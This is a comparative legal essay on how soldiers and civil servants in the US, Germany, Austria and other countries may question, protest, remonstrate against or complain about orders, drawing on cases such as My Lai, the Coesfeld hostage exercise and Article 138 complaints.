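The Orders Project tells soldiers to assume that they must comply immediately unless told otherwise, even while they seek clarification. Several armies put clarification first. The US Army's 2006 leadership manual told leaders who thought an order illegal to seek clarification from the person who gave it before proceeding. Canada's 2001 code of conduct tells a soldier who receives a questionable order to seek clarification and then, if the order still seems questionable, to carry it out unless it is manifestly unlawful.

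Italy makes objecting a duty. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful order* (Sergio, 2026) quotes Italian military law, which defines obedience as the "prompt, respectful and loyal execution of orders". Yet under Article 729 of the regulations that accompany the military code, a soldier who believes that an order breaks the rules in force must tell the superior who gave it and explain why. If the superior confirms the order, the soldier must carry it out. German and Austrian officials have a more formal duty of this kind. Under Spain's Royal Ordinances of 2009, a soldier who thinks he ought to object does so to whoever gave the order, but if objecting would harm the mission, he waits until he has completed it.

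The American sheet differs from these texts mainly because it is written for a different reader. The Orders Project is trying to keep an individual soldier out of court, and a soldier who delays may have committed an offence by the time the answer arrives. An army writing doctrine can accept a thirty-second pause if it prevents a massacre. The project's advice is sound for an order to move to another barracks, which the superior can reverse an hour later, but poor for the mortar sergeant, because clarification is too late once the bombs have landed. The advice is also hard to follow, because the soldier has to carry out the order while she waits for written clarification of it. She will have the answer before she acts only if the preparations take longer than getting a reply.

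### What the superior may answer

If the captain withdraws the order, the sergeant no longer has to carry it out, but she must tell her crew at once because they have been getting ready to fire. Superiors often withdraw an order without saying so, by telling a soldier to wait and never returning to the subject. In that case, the sergeant should ask whether the order still stands before she packs up the mortar.

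An officer whose order is questioned may amend it, for instance by telling the soldier to fire smoke on the road instead, and she must then obey the amended order. If the amendment contradicts someone else's order, Canadian regulations require her to point out the conflict to the officer who gave the later order, and to obey the later order if that officer insists. American courts will not convict a soldier for choosing one of two conflicting orders when he could not carry out both, but this defence failed for a man who stayed in bed and obeyed neither order.

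If the captain confirms the order, she has to carry it out unless she knows it is unlawful or its illegality is obvious. Refusing now may bring a heavier punishment than refusing before she asked. A soldier who disobeys a brigade commander's order passed down through sergeants has only failed to obey an ordinary order. If she asks an officer about it and he personally orders her to comply, disobeying becomes the much more serious offence of defying a superior officer. American courts limit this by refusing to punish disobedience of an order that was repeated only to increase the penalty.

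Or he may say nothing. The original order then remains in force, and under The Orders Project's advice she should already be carrying it out. But if she asked whether the family has left the cellar and got no reply, she still has no confirmation that it has, and she is no safer in firing than before. If she has time and a working radio, she can at least repeat the question to the next officer up.

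The superior may also give the task to someone else. The Military Law Task Force's *FAQs on refusing illegal orders* (2025) recommends using a commander's open-door policy, which lets any soldier come and talk to him, because a respectful conversation may lead to a different duty or removal from the deployment list. Reassignment spares the soldier from carrying out the order but doesn't resolve her concern, because another crew may now fire on the house without knowing what she saw.

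Questioning an order can help a soldier who later refuses it, even if the order stands. The Orders Project suggests that her lawyer establish whether she asked a higher authority to clarify or amend the order, and whether she had to exhaust other remedies before disobeying.

### Orders that stay vague

A question can change an order without open disagreement because it makes the superior say plainly what he had left vague. Suppose a captain tells a sergeant to "deal with" some prisoners, and she asks whether he wants them taken to the rear or held until trucks arrive. If he was just careless, he picks one. If he was hinting at something worse, he must now either say it with the crew listening or drop it. Many people who would hint at a killing would not order one outright, and a superior who backs down can pretend he never meant anything else.

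Some superiors keep orders vague to avoid that choice. American courts partly protect subordinates by not punishing them for failing to follow an order with no clear content. In 1983, for example, a lieutenant told a drunken soldier to report to his place of duty. The soldier's superiors did not want him at the motor pool, where he normally worked, but the lieutenant never said where else he should go. The court found that the lieutenant had given no clear order. But a soldier who commits a crime on a hint may be unable to prove that anyone ordered it, even with witnesses. Several men from Calley's company testified that Captain Medina had ordered everyone in My Lai killed, but Medina denied it and a court-martial acquitted him.

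Asking repeatedly for clarification does not always produce an answer. Captain Ian Fishback, an American paratrooper who had served in Afghanistan and Iraq, wrote to Senator John McCain in September 2005 that he had spent 17 months trying to find out which standards governed the treatment of detainees. He had asked his battalion commander, several military lawyers, an inspector general's office and the Secretary of the Army, among others, and had received no clear and consistent answer. That December Congress passed a law that limited the Defense Department's interrogators to the techniques in the army's field manual, years after the soldiers Fishback had served with needed the answer.

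A subordinate who cannot get an answer can tell her superior her own lawful reading of the order and act on it: "I'll hold the prisoners here until the trucks come, unless you tell me otherwise." He then has to speak up if he wants anything else. This is safer than quietly reinterpreting the order, because he knows what she is doing.

Some orders are vague by accident. At Balaclava in 1854 Lord Raglan, the British commander, sent his cavalry a written order to stop the enemy carrying away the guns. Raglan could see from the heights which guns he meant. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley, could not, so he asked the officer who had brought the order. The officer waved an arm, apparently towards the main Russian battery. Lucan had asked the right question, but he asked the messenger instead of Raglan. Lord Cardigan, whose Light Brigade was to attack, pointed out that there were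 guns in front of him and on both sides. Lucan replied that Raglan wanted it done, and Cardigan led the charge, in which more than a hundred men died.

### Asking someone outside the chain of command

Superiors cannot answer some questions either. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, points out that American officers have a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. A company commander who worries that her troops should not be patrolling an American city can ask her colonel, but he is unlikely to know much more about the Constitution than she does. The Orders Project tells soldiers in doubt to consult the chain of command, a military lawyer, an inspector general or a chaplain immediately, if circumstances permit.

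Military lawyers are the natural people to ask, provided their advice is candid. On a Lawfare podcast about the boat strikes, a former military lawyer recalled that colleagues who disagreed would argue until they reached workable advice, and said that this seemed to have changed early in 2025. According to PBS's *Military personnel seek legal advice on whether Trump ordered missions are lawful*, some troops have asked non-profit organisations for advice about the strikes and the deployments to American cities. One is The Orders Project, which the National Institute of Military Justice created and Whistleblower Aid now manages. Soldiers can email the project, which may refer them to a vetted lawyer for a confidential consultation after an initial review.

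This service has had critics since it began. *Why the “Orders Project” is troubling* (2020), an article on a Duke University website, objects that military members might misunderstand its offer of "second opinions". They would most likely think that a private lawyer's doubts suspend the order or excuse disobedience, which is false. The Military Law Task Force, which is far more sympathetic to refusal, warns that a civilian lawyer is very unlikely to be able to say definitively whether an order is legal. Consulting a lawyer is therefore most useful before an order arrives or after the soldier has carried it out. While she is deciding whether to obey, a lawyer can explain her risks but cannot remove them.

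### Obeying under protest

A soldier who obeys under protest should give her superior her reason in a sentence, say that she will carry out the order, and ask him to note the objection. Without the reason, he learns only that she is unhappy, and he may hear a refusal if she doesn't say she will comply.

The Orders Project has no model wording for a protest, but it advises soldiers who feel compelled to obey an order to do so "while preserving your rights". They should do only what the order requires. They should also write down who gave it, when and where, the circumstances and the witnesses, and keep the notes in a secure place. Notes made at the time are better evidence than a memory reconstructed for a trial. An entry in the unit's log, or a message the superior received, shows more convincingly than private notes that he knew about the objection. Formal complaints after the event are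 a separate remedy.

American law attaches no special effect to a protest. The offence of wilful disobedience requires intentional noncompliance, so a soldier who obeys while objecting does not commit it. The same is true in Britain, where section 12 of the Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to disobey a lawful command intentionally or recklessly. In both systems a soldier can safely protest as long as she is civil. It is harder to say how the protest affects her legal position if the order turns out to have been unlawful.

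### Whether protest protects the subordinate

An American soldier who obeys an order under protest can lose the defence of superior orders, because the protest may show she knew the order was unlawful. The judge at Calley's court-martial told the jury they could consider his rank, education, training, age, combat experience and any other evidence in deciding what he knew. A recorded protest would count, and one that said "this is a war crime, but I will fire as ordered" would be strong evidence that the soldier knew the order was unlawful.

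A protest does not necessarily prove that a soldier knew an order was unlawful. She can doubt its lawfulness without being sure, or object to it as dangerous or pointless without thinking about the law. "I can see people in the yard and don't know who they are" records a doubt about facts. The captain's answer may matter more than the protest. If he says that the drone shows armed men and that a lawyer has approved the target, her record helps show that she honestly believed the attack was lawful. If he says "fire anyway", she has a written record of an unresolved doubt. That leaves her worse off than a soldier who noticed nothing, though still better off than one who knew and kept quiet, if the truth comes out. The record may also count in her favour at sentencing, and it helps prove that the order was given.

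A protest does not excuse obeying a manifestly unlawful order, and English criminal law is stricter still. In *R v Clegg* (1995), the appeal of a soldier who had shot a passenger in a car at a Northern Ireland checkpoint, the House of Lords remarked that English law has no general defence of superior orders. A British soldier who commits murder under protest is therefore still guilty of murder, and her protest shows that she had doubts beforehand.

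A protest protects a subordinate best when the order is lawful but foolish. It shows that the superior heard the warning and went ahead anyway, and so deserves the blame for the bad plan. Cardigan came home from the Crimea a hero, while Raglan blamed Lucan for the Charge of the Light Brigade and the government recalled Lucan. Lucan defended himself with the written order, which persuaded many later readers that Raglan had given a bad order but did not get Lucan his command back.

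Protesting an order may also make it easier to obey. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one version 26 of 40 went to the highest level, and many of those who obeyed had objected aloud. Milgram argued in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that such dissent could relieve the strain of obeying and so help people to continue. Laboratory volunteers are not soldiers, but a sergeant whose objection has been noted may well feel that the decision is no longer hers. She can guard against this by recording a question and its answer instead of a general objection: "06.12, asked whether the family had left; captain says the drone shows the house empty." If she has no answer to record, she should ask again before she fires.

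## Remonstration in German law

An American or British soldier who protests and then obeys remains just as responsible for the act. German civil servants, such as police officers, tax inspectors and the civilian staff of the armed forces, have a procedure called remonstration that can relieve them of that responsibility. German soldiers follow different rules, which involve less procedure but give them at least as much protection for most orders.

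### How an official remonstrates

Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act makes officials fully and personally responsible for the legality of everything they do on duty, and section 62 obliges them to carry out their superiors' instructions. An official who received an unlawful instruction would therefore be at fault whether she obeyed or refused, unless she could object.

Suppose a section head in the Bundeswehr's procurement office tells an official to buy mortar sights from a particular firm without inviting tenders, and the official thinks this breaks procurement law. She must tell him so without delay. If he insists and she still has doubts, she must go to his superior, the head of division. If the head of division confirms the instruction, she has to place the order but is no longer responsible for its legality. She can demand the confirmation in writing.

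An official who thinks a purchase she has been told to make is illegal is relieved of responsibility only after she has objected to both her section head and the head of division, according to *Informations- und Fragerecht eines Abgeordneten bezüglich Remonstrationen von Beamten* (2021), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. If she gives up after the section head insists, she still has to place the order and remains responsible for it. The paper's account of the purpose of remonstration suggests why. Remonstration relieves the official, but it also lets the authority check its own instructions, because the constitution binds it to the law. If objecting to the section head were enough, she could free herself with a passing remark, and nobody outside the section would learn that someone thought the purchase illegal. Responsibility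 also passes to the superior who confirms the instruction, and the head of division can accept it knowingly only if she has told him what is wrong.

Confirmation has no effect if the instruction would violate human dignity, or if the act is a crime or a regulatory offence (a minor breach that carries a fine, such as driving through a red light) and the official can recognise it as one. If the procurement official knows that the firm is paying the section head a share of the price, she must not place the order, no matter how many superiors confirm it.

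If delay would be dangerous and the next superior cannot decide in time, the immediate superior can demand that the official act at once. This demand has the same effect as a confirmation from above, with the same exceptions. The natural reading of Section 63 is that an objection suspends an instruction unless the matter is urgent. The section does not say so outright, but the duty to carry out the instruction follows its confirmation, and a special rule for emergencies would make little sense if the official always had to comply in the meantime.

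Most police officers and teachers work for the federal states, where a parallel law applies. The Landesschulamt Sachsen-Anhalt, a state school authority, reprints it for its staff. The law makes officials equally responsible for the legality of their acts and obliges them to advise their superiors. An official who thinks an instruction is lawful but foolish can say so under the duty to advise, but cannot remonstrate, because remonstration concerns only legality.

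### The Austrian rule

Austrian officials have to raise an objection with only one superior. Under section 44 of the Austrian Civil Service Act of 1979, an official may decline an instruction if the person giving it lacks the authority to do so or if following it would break the criminal law. If he thinks an instruction is unlawful for some other reason, he must tell the superior before he complies, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The superior must then issue the instruction in writing, or it counts as withdrawn.

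Under the Austrian rule, an official who questions an instruction and gets no reply can wait for written confirmation before acting. An American soldier in the same position is still bound by the order, and a German official has to pursue the matter herself. The Austrian rule probably stops many doubtful instructions, because a superior who would readily repeat an instruction over the telephone may not want to sign it. The drawback is that no second superior has to review the instruction, so a section head who is willing to sign can insist on his own mistake.

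Neither rule would be much use to a mortar crew, because both countries let a superior demand immediate action in an emergency, and most combat situations are emergencies. The procedures work best for instructions that take days to carry out and leave a written record.

### Which orders bind a German soldier

German soldiers have no two-stage procedure for orders. But under section 11(3) of the Soldiers Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten*, 1956), the official's rules also apply to a soldier who takes instructions from someone without the power of military command. A major who works for a civilian head of section in the defence ministry must therefore remonstrate as an official would.

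How a soldier may respond to an order in the strict sense depends on what is wrong with it. The Bundeswehr's army training slides sort orders into four groups.

| Order | What is wrong with it | The soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Nothing | must obey |
| Unlawful but binding | It breaches a service regulation, a law without criminal penalties, or a minor rule of international law | must obey and can complain afterwards |
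| Not binding | It has no service purpose, violates human dignity, or demands something unreasonable | need not obey |
| Forbidden | It would be a crime or a serious breach of international law | must not obey |

If an order violates human dignity, the soldier's duty can depend on whether the dignity is his own or someone else's. If a sergeant orders a recruit to crawl through the canteen barking, the recruit may refuse or obey. If the sergeant orders him to make another recruit do it, obeying may well be a crime, in which case he must refuse.

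Soldiers have to obey some orders that officials must not carry out. The slides give the example of a junior leader who tells his driver to cross a junction at a red light. This is normally a regulatory offence, so the driver has to obey. An official who recognised the offence could not lawfully comply, even if two superiors had confirmed the order. The order stops being binding if the driver is likely to commit a crime by obeying it, such as killing someone at the junction, but a remote chance is not enough. The driver therefore has to judge how likely a crime is, which is easy at an empty junction and much harder in traffic.

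### Who is responsible for the order

Section 10 of the Soldiers Act makes superiors responsible for the orders they give. For most orders, a soldier is therefore free of responsibility from the start, whereas an official must first object twice. In *Strenger Verweis wegen Einfahrens in einen für den Verkehr gesperrten Bereich* (2022), a disciplinary judgment, the 2. Wehrdienstsenat of the Federal Administrative Court held that a soldier who carries out an unlawful but binding order is not at fault for the breaches of duty this involves. Even a soldier who follows a dangerous order that does not bind him can plead that he acted under orders, as long as he commits no crime.

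The driver in that case had taken a bus into a closed part of a training area. According to the charge, he ended up in the target zone of a range where another unit had already started shooting. The Truppendienstkammer (2021), the military court that heard the case first, accepted that he had blamelessly believed he was under a binding order. The appeal judges overturned that decision and gave him a severe reprimand. In their view, a soldier who mistakenly thinks he has an order is treated like someone who wrongly believes he is acting in an emergency, and is excused only if he could not have avoided the mistake. A driver who is unsure whether he has been ordered through a barrier or merely waved through it should therefore ask.

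No procedure can relieve a soldier of responsibility for carrying out a criminal order. The act is unlawful even if he believes the order is valid, and at most a court could excuse him.

A soldier who doubts an order can object to the superior who gave it by making a *Gegenvorstellung*. This has no prescribed form or stages, and no second superior has to review it. It does not suspend the order, though the superior may decide to wait. If the superior repeats the order, the soldier must obey unless the order is not binding. The soldier can complain afterwards under the Wehrbeschwerdeordnung, the military complaints code.

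A right to remonstrate would give soldiers little extra protection, since most are already free of responsibility for orders that are unlawful but not criminal. But they lack the second opinion that remonstration would provide. When a German mortar sergeant tells her captain that there are people in the farmhouse and he repeats the order, nobody is obliged to tell the battalion commander. There may be no time for that in an attack, but there usually is in barracks, where a superior has often planned an exercise days ahead.

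### Honest mistakes

A soldier can misjudge an order by obeying a criminal one that he thinks is legal, or by refusing a valid one that he thinks is invalid.

Under section 5 of the Military Penal Code, reprinted as *Wehrstrafgesetz* (2002) on the military law website Deutsches Wehrrecht, a subordinate who commits a crime on orders is guilty only if he recognises that the act is unlawful or if this is obvious from the circumstances he knows. Recognising means being certain, so a soldier who only doubts the order keeps his defence unless the crime was obvious, and he doesn't lose it just by telling his captain about his doubts. Even if he is guilty, the court can reduce his sentence if the situation in which he carried out the order makes his guilt slight, and for less serious offences it can waive punishment.

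Under Section 22, a soldier who refuses an order because he wrongly thinks it criminal is not punished if he could not have avoided the mistake. If he wrongly thinks the order is not binding for another reason, for instance because he finds it degrading, the law also requires that he could not reasonably have been expected to obey and use his legal remedies. If he could have been expected to do so, the court may still decide not to punish him.

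This seems sensible, because a complaint can at least partly put right an unnecessary humiliation but cannot bring back someone a soldier has shot. The law can therefore ask a soldier to put up with a wrong to himself for a while, but not to commit a crime against someone else and complain later. Conscientious objections to orders that are neither criminal nor degrading raise separate questions. One example is Major Florian Pfaff's refusal in 2003 to work on software he thought might support the Iraq war.

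Under Section 22, a soldier also commits no offence if he refuses an order that he wrongly believes to be binding, because he had no duty to obey it.

### The hostage exercise at Coesfeld

The leading case on section 5 arose from basic training. In April 2004 about 80 recruits, roughly half of them conscripts, joined a training company in Coesfeld, in western Germany. Two platoon leaders came up with the idea of a hostage-taking exercise. The company commander approved it, and the platoon leaders told the instructors so at a meeting.

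The rules for basic training contained no such exercise. The Bundeswehr ran one only for trained soldiers with orders to go abroad, at three centres, after a lesson and with psychologists involved. Anyone taking part could stop it with a hand signal. In February 2004 the army command had sent its units, including the company in Coesfeld, a letter reminding them of this.

On the night of 8 June the platoon leaders sent the recruits on a march after telling them that terrorists had been seen in the area. Masked instructors ambushed them in the early morning, when most of the recruits had been on duty for about 24 hours. The instructors tied the recruits' hands behind their backs with cable ties, blindfolded them and drove them to a sandpit, where another instructor interrogated each group for about half an hour. He made recruits hold tree trunks or kneel in painful positions, threatened to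 shoot them and had a machine gun fired nearby. He and an assistant pumped water into some recruits' mouths, leaving a few unable to breathe properly. Some recruits learned only during the interrogation that they could end it by saying "Tiffy", the company's word for a weakling.

In August 2007 the regional court in Münster gave the interrogator a suspended sentence of eighteen months. It fined one member of the ambush party 2,400 euros for posing for a photograph with his foot on the back of a bound recruit, "like a hunter presenting his prey". It acquitted two other members because they had believed the exercise was lawful and so, in the court's view, had not intended to do wrong.

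On 14 January 2009 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2009) set aside both acquittals and the verdict on the man in the photograph, and sent the three cases back for a new trial. The regional court had applied the ordinary rule of criminal law, under which a mistake about the facts can remove intent even if it was careless. The federal judges held that section 5 applies instead when a soldier mistakenly believes that an order justifies his act. The instructors' belief could excuse them only if they had not recognised that they were committing a crime and this was not obvious.

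The judges defined "obvious" as what everyone recognises without further thought and what is beyond all doubt. The test is whether a conscientious, dutiful average soldier would have recognised this with the accused's actual knowledge, including knowledge of earlier events, orders, instruction and service regulations. A recruit in his second week could therefore have an excuse for obeying an order when an instructor who has completed the official hostage course would not.

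On that definition, the case against the instructors looked strong. Some had taken the official course, so they knew how far the Coesfeld version departed from it. They had apparently discussed a coming change in the training rules that might allow such exercises in basic training, which suggests they knew the existing rules did not. Even being told that the commander had approved the exercise counted against them, because nobody would have needed to mention his approval if the rules had plainly allowed it.

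The judges also held that the instructors' silence was evidence. Nobody at the meeting had asked for details of the interrogations, which suggested that the men already knew the recruits would suffer physical and mental stress and were at least indifferent to exactly how. A court may therefore treat a soldier's silence as a sign of knowledge, even if he kept quiet to avoid learning too much. This usefully offsets the American rule, under which a soldier can lose her defence by asking.

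In a companion judgment on the same day, the BGH (2009) overturned the verdict on an assistant instructor who had been in the June ambush party. The regional court had fined him for deliberately tightening one recruit's cable ties after the recruit had told him they were fine. It had acquitted him over a second exercise in August, when he accompanied his own group to the ambush. The federal judges thought that instructors who had expected something milder would have expressed surprise or disapproval at the debriefing after the June exercise. They also found it hard to believe that he still thought the exercise permissible when he took part again in August.

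### Object or refuse

A subordinate normally need not investigate the facts, but the judges also stated that he "must" object or refuse if what he knows convinces him that the order is criminal, or would convince him if he weren't blind to the law.

Taken literally, that would let a soldier object and then commit the crime. That cannot be right, because section 11 of the Soldiers Act forbids him to obey an order that would be a crime, and a soldier who is convinced that it is one has no excuse under section 5. In Coesfeld, the judges added that the instructors should not have carried out the order at all if it was obviously illegal. The better reading is that a soldier may start by objecting, because the superior may withdraw the order or mention a fact that shows it is lawful. If neither happens, he has to refuse.

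Objecting at the instructors' meeting would have been fairly easy. They were not under fire, the exercise was hours or days away, and any of them could have asked which regulation allowed it. But asking is harder in a room full of colleagues who have already agreed, especially when the company commander has too. A duty to object gives a hesitant instructor a justification for speaking up when no one else does.

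### Career effects and secrecy

An official who remonstrates has some protection against career consequences. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the authority keeps a remonstration in the file on the matter it concerns, not in the official's personnel file, and that usually only her superiors know about it. They argue that this privacy helps officials overcome their inhibitions about remonstrating, and that publicity could damage their careers or expose them to public hostility.

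The procedure is weak because those superiors are also the people most likely to influence her next appraisal. Keeping the remonstration out of the personnel file hides it from a future employer in another ministry, but not from the section head whose instruction she called illegal. Section 63 relieves her of liability for the instruction, but he may still resent her for objecting.

The same secrecy makes it hard to tell whether remonstration works. No statute specifically governs the disclosure of remonstrations, and because they are kept in the files on individual matters, an authority could count them only by searching those files or keeping a separate list. A member of parliament can ask the government how many there have been, and the research service sees no privacy objection to answering as long as nobody can identify the officials. If an answer would identify someone, the government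 can anonymise it or give it to a committee in private. But a number alone would be hard to interpret, because an authority with no remonstrations may give only lawful instructions or may have officials who are afraid to object.

Soldiers' objections are even harder to count, because a *Gegenvorstellung* can be a single sentence spoken on a parade ground. Whether anyone remembers it may depend on how the order turned out.

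### Border controls

Remonstration can do little to change a policy that comes from the top, as the border controls of 2025 show. In May 2025 the new interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, instructed the Federal Police to turn back people who asked for asylum at the border, with exceptions for vulnerable groups. On 2 June the Berlin Administrative Court held in urgent proceedings that officers had acted unlawfully in sending three Somalis back to Poland without first establishing which European state was responsible for their claims. Dobrindt treated the ruling as applying only to those three people and continued the policy.

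After the Berlin decision, an officer at the Polish border who doubted the instruction could cite a court ruling, which most officials who remonstrate cannot do. She had to object to her immediate superior and, if he insisted, to the next one up. Neither could withdraw the minister's instruction, so in practice they could do little except confirm it. She then had to turn people back, and responsibility passed to whoever had confirmed the instruction, unless she could recognise that she was committing an offence or violating human dignity. The decision did not settle whether either exception applied, because an unlawful administrative act is often not a crime. Remonstration would have protected the officer but would not have helped the people she sent back.

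## Obeying first and complaining afterwards

Most soldiers who think an order is wrong but not criminal have to carry it out first and ask for a review later. American and German law both provide a formal procedure for requesting one. A review can take weeks or years, so its value depends largely on whether anyone can still repair the damage.

### Article 138

Article 138 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice lets any member of the American armed forces complain of a wrong by a commanding officer (United States Code, *Art. 138. Complaints of wrongs*, 2023). The soldier must first ask the commander to put the matter right. If the commander refuses, the soldier may complain to any superior commissioned officer, who must forward the complaint to the officer, usually a general, with the power to send the commander before a general court-martial. That officer examines the complaint, takes "proper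 measures" to redress the wrong, and as soon as possible sends the civilian secretary in charge of the service a statement of the complaint and what was done about it.

The first step lets a commander change his mind before his superiors hear of the matter. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Complaints of Wrongs against CO*, a marine must make the request in writing, and the commander should reply in writing, ordinarily within 30 days. Army rules give a soldier 90 days from discovering the wrong to complain, not counting the time the commander takes to reply. The article itself sets no time limit for the general's inquiry, and the procedure does not lead to a court, but a general who dismisses a complaint must report it to a civilian.

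The U.S. Army's *Article 138 Complaints* defines a wrong as something that affects the soldier personally and is illegal, beyond the commander's authority, arbitrary or materially unfair. Common examples include unreasonable refusals of leave and promotion orders revoked for unknown reasons. A soldier can therefore win a complaint about an order she had to obey. Kathleen Gilberd, writing for the Military Law Task Force, notes that the wrong may also be a commander's failure to control the people under him. For example, a soldier whose sergeant bullies her can complain about the captain who let it happen.

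Soldiers cannot use Article 138 for matters that have their own review procedure, such as courts-martial and the minor punishments that commanders impose without trial. According to a U.S. Army information sheet (2018), a complaint is generally not appropriate where another procedure already provides notice, a chance to reply and review by a superior. A soldier who refuses an unfair order and receives a minor punishment must therefore appeal against the punishment, so Article 138 is more useful to soldiers who obeyed.

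### The German complaints code

Under the Wehrbeschwerdeordnung, a German soldier may complain if she believes that a superior or an office of the Bundeswehr has treated her wrongly, or that a comrade has harmed her by breaching his duty. She must wait at least one night, which gives her time to calm down, and complain within a month of learning of the cause. Soldiers may not complain jointly.

The complaint usually goes to the superior of the person it concerns, so the battalion commander decides a complaint about a company commander. If he rejects it or hasn't decided within a month, the soldier can make a further complaint to the next level up. In a case before the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2019), an officer had done this in August 2018 after a month without a decision, because he feared that a late place on a course would delay his promotion to major. After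 the further complaint, a soldier can go to a military court, and sometimes to the Federal Administrative Court on points of law.

The two military stages were a deliberate break with the Wehrmacht, the armed forces of the Nazi period. According to a parliamentary report on the original code in the Bundestag's records, a Wehrmacht soldier had to renew a rejected complaint with each higher superior, sometimes seven times or more, and very few had the stamina. Superiors can cancel an order because it was foolish, but the courts can only examine whether it was lawful. If the soldier has already carried out a wrong order, the decision on her complaint must state that the order should not have been given.

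The code forbids superiors to treat a soldier worse because her complaint was late, misdirected or unfounded.

The most recent overhaul of military disciplinary law made only small changes to the complaints code. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Neuordnung des Wehrdisziplinarrechts* (2024), updated the code's cross-references and moved one decision in appeals from the military court to its presiding judge. It also strengthened the role of the soldiers' elected spokesperson. The superior deciding a complaint now hears the spokesperson in some cases about personnel matters, unless the complainant objects. Parliament passed the bill in October 2024, and it took effect in April 2025.

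### When a complaint suspends an order

A complaint against a military order does not suspend the order. The superior who decides the complaint may suspend the order in the meantime, and a court may do so later.

There are two main exceptions. A complaint against a disciplinary punishment generally suspends the punishment if the soldier lodges it in time. A complaint also suspends an official decision, such as a demand to repay money, if it takes the place of the objection a citizen would make.

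Relying on an exception is risky, as the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Feststellung eines Sicherheitsrisikos; Verweigerung der Befolgung der Nutzungsuntersagung des BwMessenger* (2025) shows. The case concerned a senior sergeant in the Bundeswehr's counter-intelligence service who had registered for the armed forces' messaging app. In December 2020 the service's information security officer banned its members from using the app with their pseudonymous official addresses. The sergeant, who was also an elected staff representative, protested by email. The reply confirmed the ban, but he kept his account and went on reading two chat groups for staff representatives. He lodged a formal complaint in July 2022, after a final warning, and deleted the app in August.

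The sergeant later said he had thought his complaint suspended the ban, and he argued that it did because the ban came from a civilian office and was not a military order. The service rated him a security risk, and the judges upheld the rating. They doubted his argument, since the ban was an internal instruction with no legal effect outside the service. They did not have to settle the point, because he had complained more than a year and a half late and a plainly inadmissible complaint does not suspend an instruction. They also warned that the administration could not work effectively if individuals could halt an instruction whenever they read the law differently. He could have deleted the app in December 2020, complained within the month and reinstalled it if he won.

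Winning can take a long time, however. The scientific officer who objected to being ordered to accept a document applied to a court in October 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled in November 2021, according to Gesetze Bayern. In January 2025 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025) ordered the defence ministry to answer complaints that an officer had made in September 2023, February 2024 and May 2024 about several senior commanders, including the head of the army, failing to act. The military courts, which hear soldiers' complaints, are also overloaded. The government's 2024 bill described the length of their disciplinary proceedings as barely defensible.

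### Routes outside the chain of command

German soldiers can also write to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces (Wehrbeauftragter des Deutschen Bundestages) without going through their superiors. According to an old brochure from the office, it follows a Swedish model and helps parliament control the armed forces. The commissioner looks into signs that someone has violated soldiers' basic rights or the principles of *Innere Führung*, the Bundeswehr's doctrine that soldiers remain citizens in uniform. In the early 2020s the office handled between 3,700 and 4,000 cases a year, some of which it opened on its own initiative. These figures don't measure how often the office gets a decision changed.

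Parliament's commissioner can demand information and make recommendations, but cannot cancel an order. A decree in the Bundestag's records requires the head of the office that receives an inquiry to answer it, the responsible disciplinary superior to investigate, and the Bundeswehr to remedy any defects the superior finds. The investigating officer may therefore be close to the problem, but he knows that the commissioner will read the result. A letter to the commissioner does not replace a formal complaint or pause the one-month deadline for filing one.

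The nearest American equivalent is an inspector general. A division's inspector general works for its commander, so he is independent of a captain but not of the general. The Defense Department's inspector general is more independent and also reports to Congress. Inspectors general investigate and make recommendations, but commanders decide what to do. Captain Fishback asked an inspector general's office, among others, for clear rules on detainees but did not get them.

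### Cancelled leave

Suppose a company commander tells a sergeant on Wednesday that he is cancelling her ten days of leave, due to begin on Friday, because he wants her to count spare parts.

In the American army, she stays and does the count. She asks the captain in writing to restore the leave or give her new dates. If he refuses, she complains to a higher officer, and the complaint goes to the general. By the time the general decides, the original dates have probably passed and she may have lost money on a flight, but the days are still in her leave account and he can tell the captain to let her take them.

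In the Bundeswehr she can complain on Thursday, once the required night has passed. She can also ask the battalion commander to suspend the cancellation, and if he does so that day, she can still leave on Friday. Otherwise she counts the parts and takes her complaint to the next superior and perhaps to a court.

Either system suits this order well. The loss is small, it falls on the person who complains, and new dates make up for most of it. If a complaint automatically suspended the order, every unpopular duty would have to wait for a senior officer's decision. A superior can also end the dispute at any stage by withdrawing the order, though this does not satisfy everyone. In a case before the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2023), superiors withdrew an order to take a test after a soldier complained, but he still went to court because he wanted a formal decision in his favour.

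But the result depends on what the leave was for. If the sergeant was going to see her dying father, new dates in the autumn are worthless, although the captain's order and the complaints procedure are the same. Somebody with the power to suspend the order then needs to hear about her father before Friday. She should explain this at once, and a telephone call to the battalion commander may help her more than a well-drafted complaint.

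### Orders that cannot be undone

Suppose the captain orders the sergeant to fire mortars at the farmhouse, and she has doubts about who is inside. If she fires and complains afterwards, a German superior can declare that the order should never have been given and discipline the captain. An American general can discipline him too, but neither can undo the harm to the family if her doubts were justified.

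The family in the house would suffer the harm, but they also cannot use either complaint system. Article 138 covers wrongs that affect the soldier personally, and the German code likewise reviews how the Bundeswehr has treated the complainant. A criminal investigation could take up the family's case, but it would also come too late.

Interim suspension closes this gap only if there is time for it. In a dispute over disciplinary powers before the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2024), the defence ministry argued that soldiers are sufficiently protected because they can ask for a measure that affects them to be suspended. That is reasonable for a transfer that takes effect next month, but it does not help a mortar sergeant who must wait overnight before she can lodge a complaint.

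Later review has some effect in advance, because a captain who expects a complaint may think harder before giving the order. This deterrent works better for leave, where the sergeant has a strong personal reason to complain, than for the farmhouse, where she took part in the attack and a complaint would draw attention to her own role.

An objection should not suspend every order whose harm is irreversible, because delay can do irreversible harm too. If the mortars hold fire while the captain's superior considers an objection, the platoon crossing the open field may lose men as a result. Armies therefore make soldiers carry out many orders that may get people killed, including foolish ones, even though a complaint afterwards cannot repair the results. The case for a pause is strongest when carrying out the order would do permanent harm and waiting would do little.

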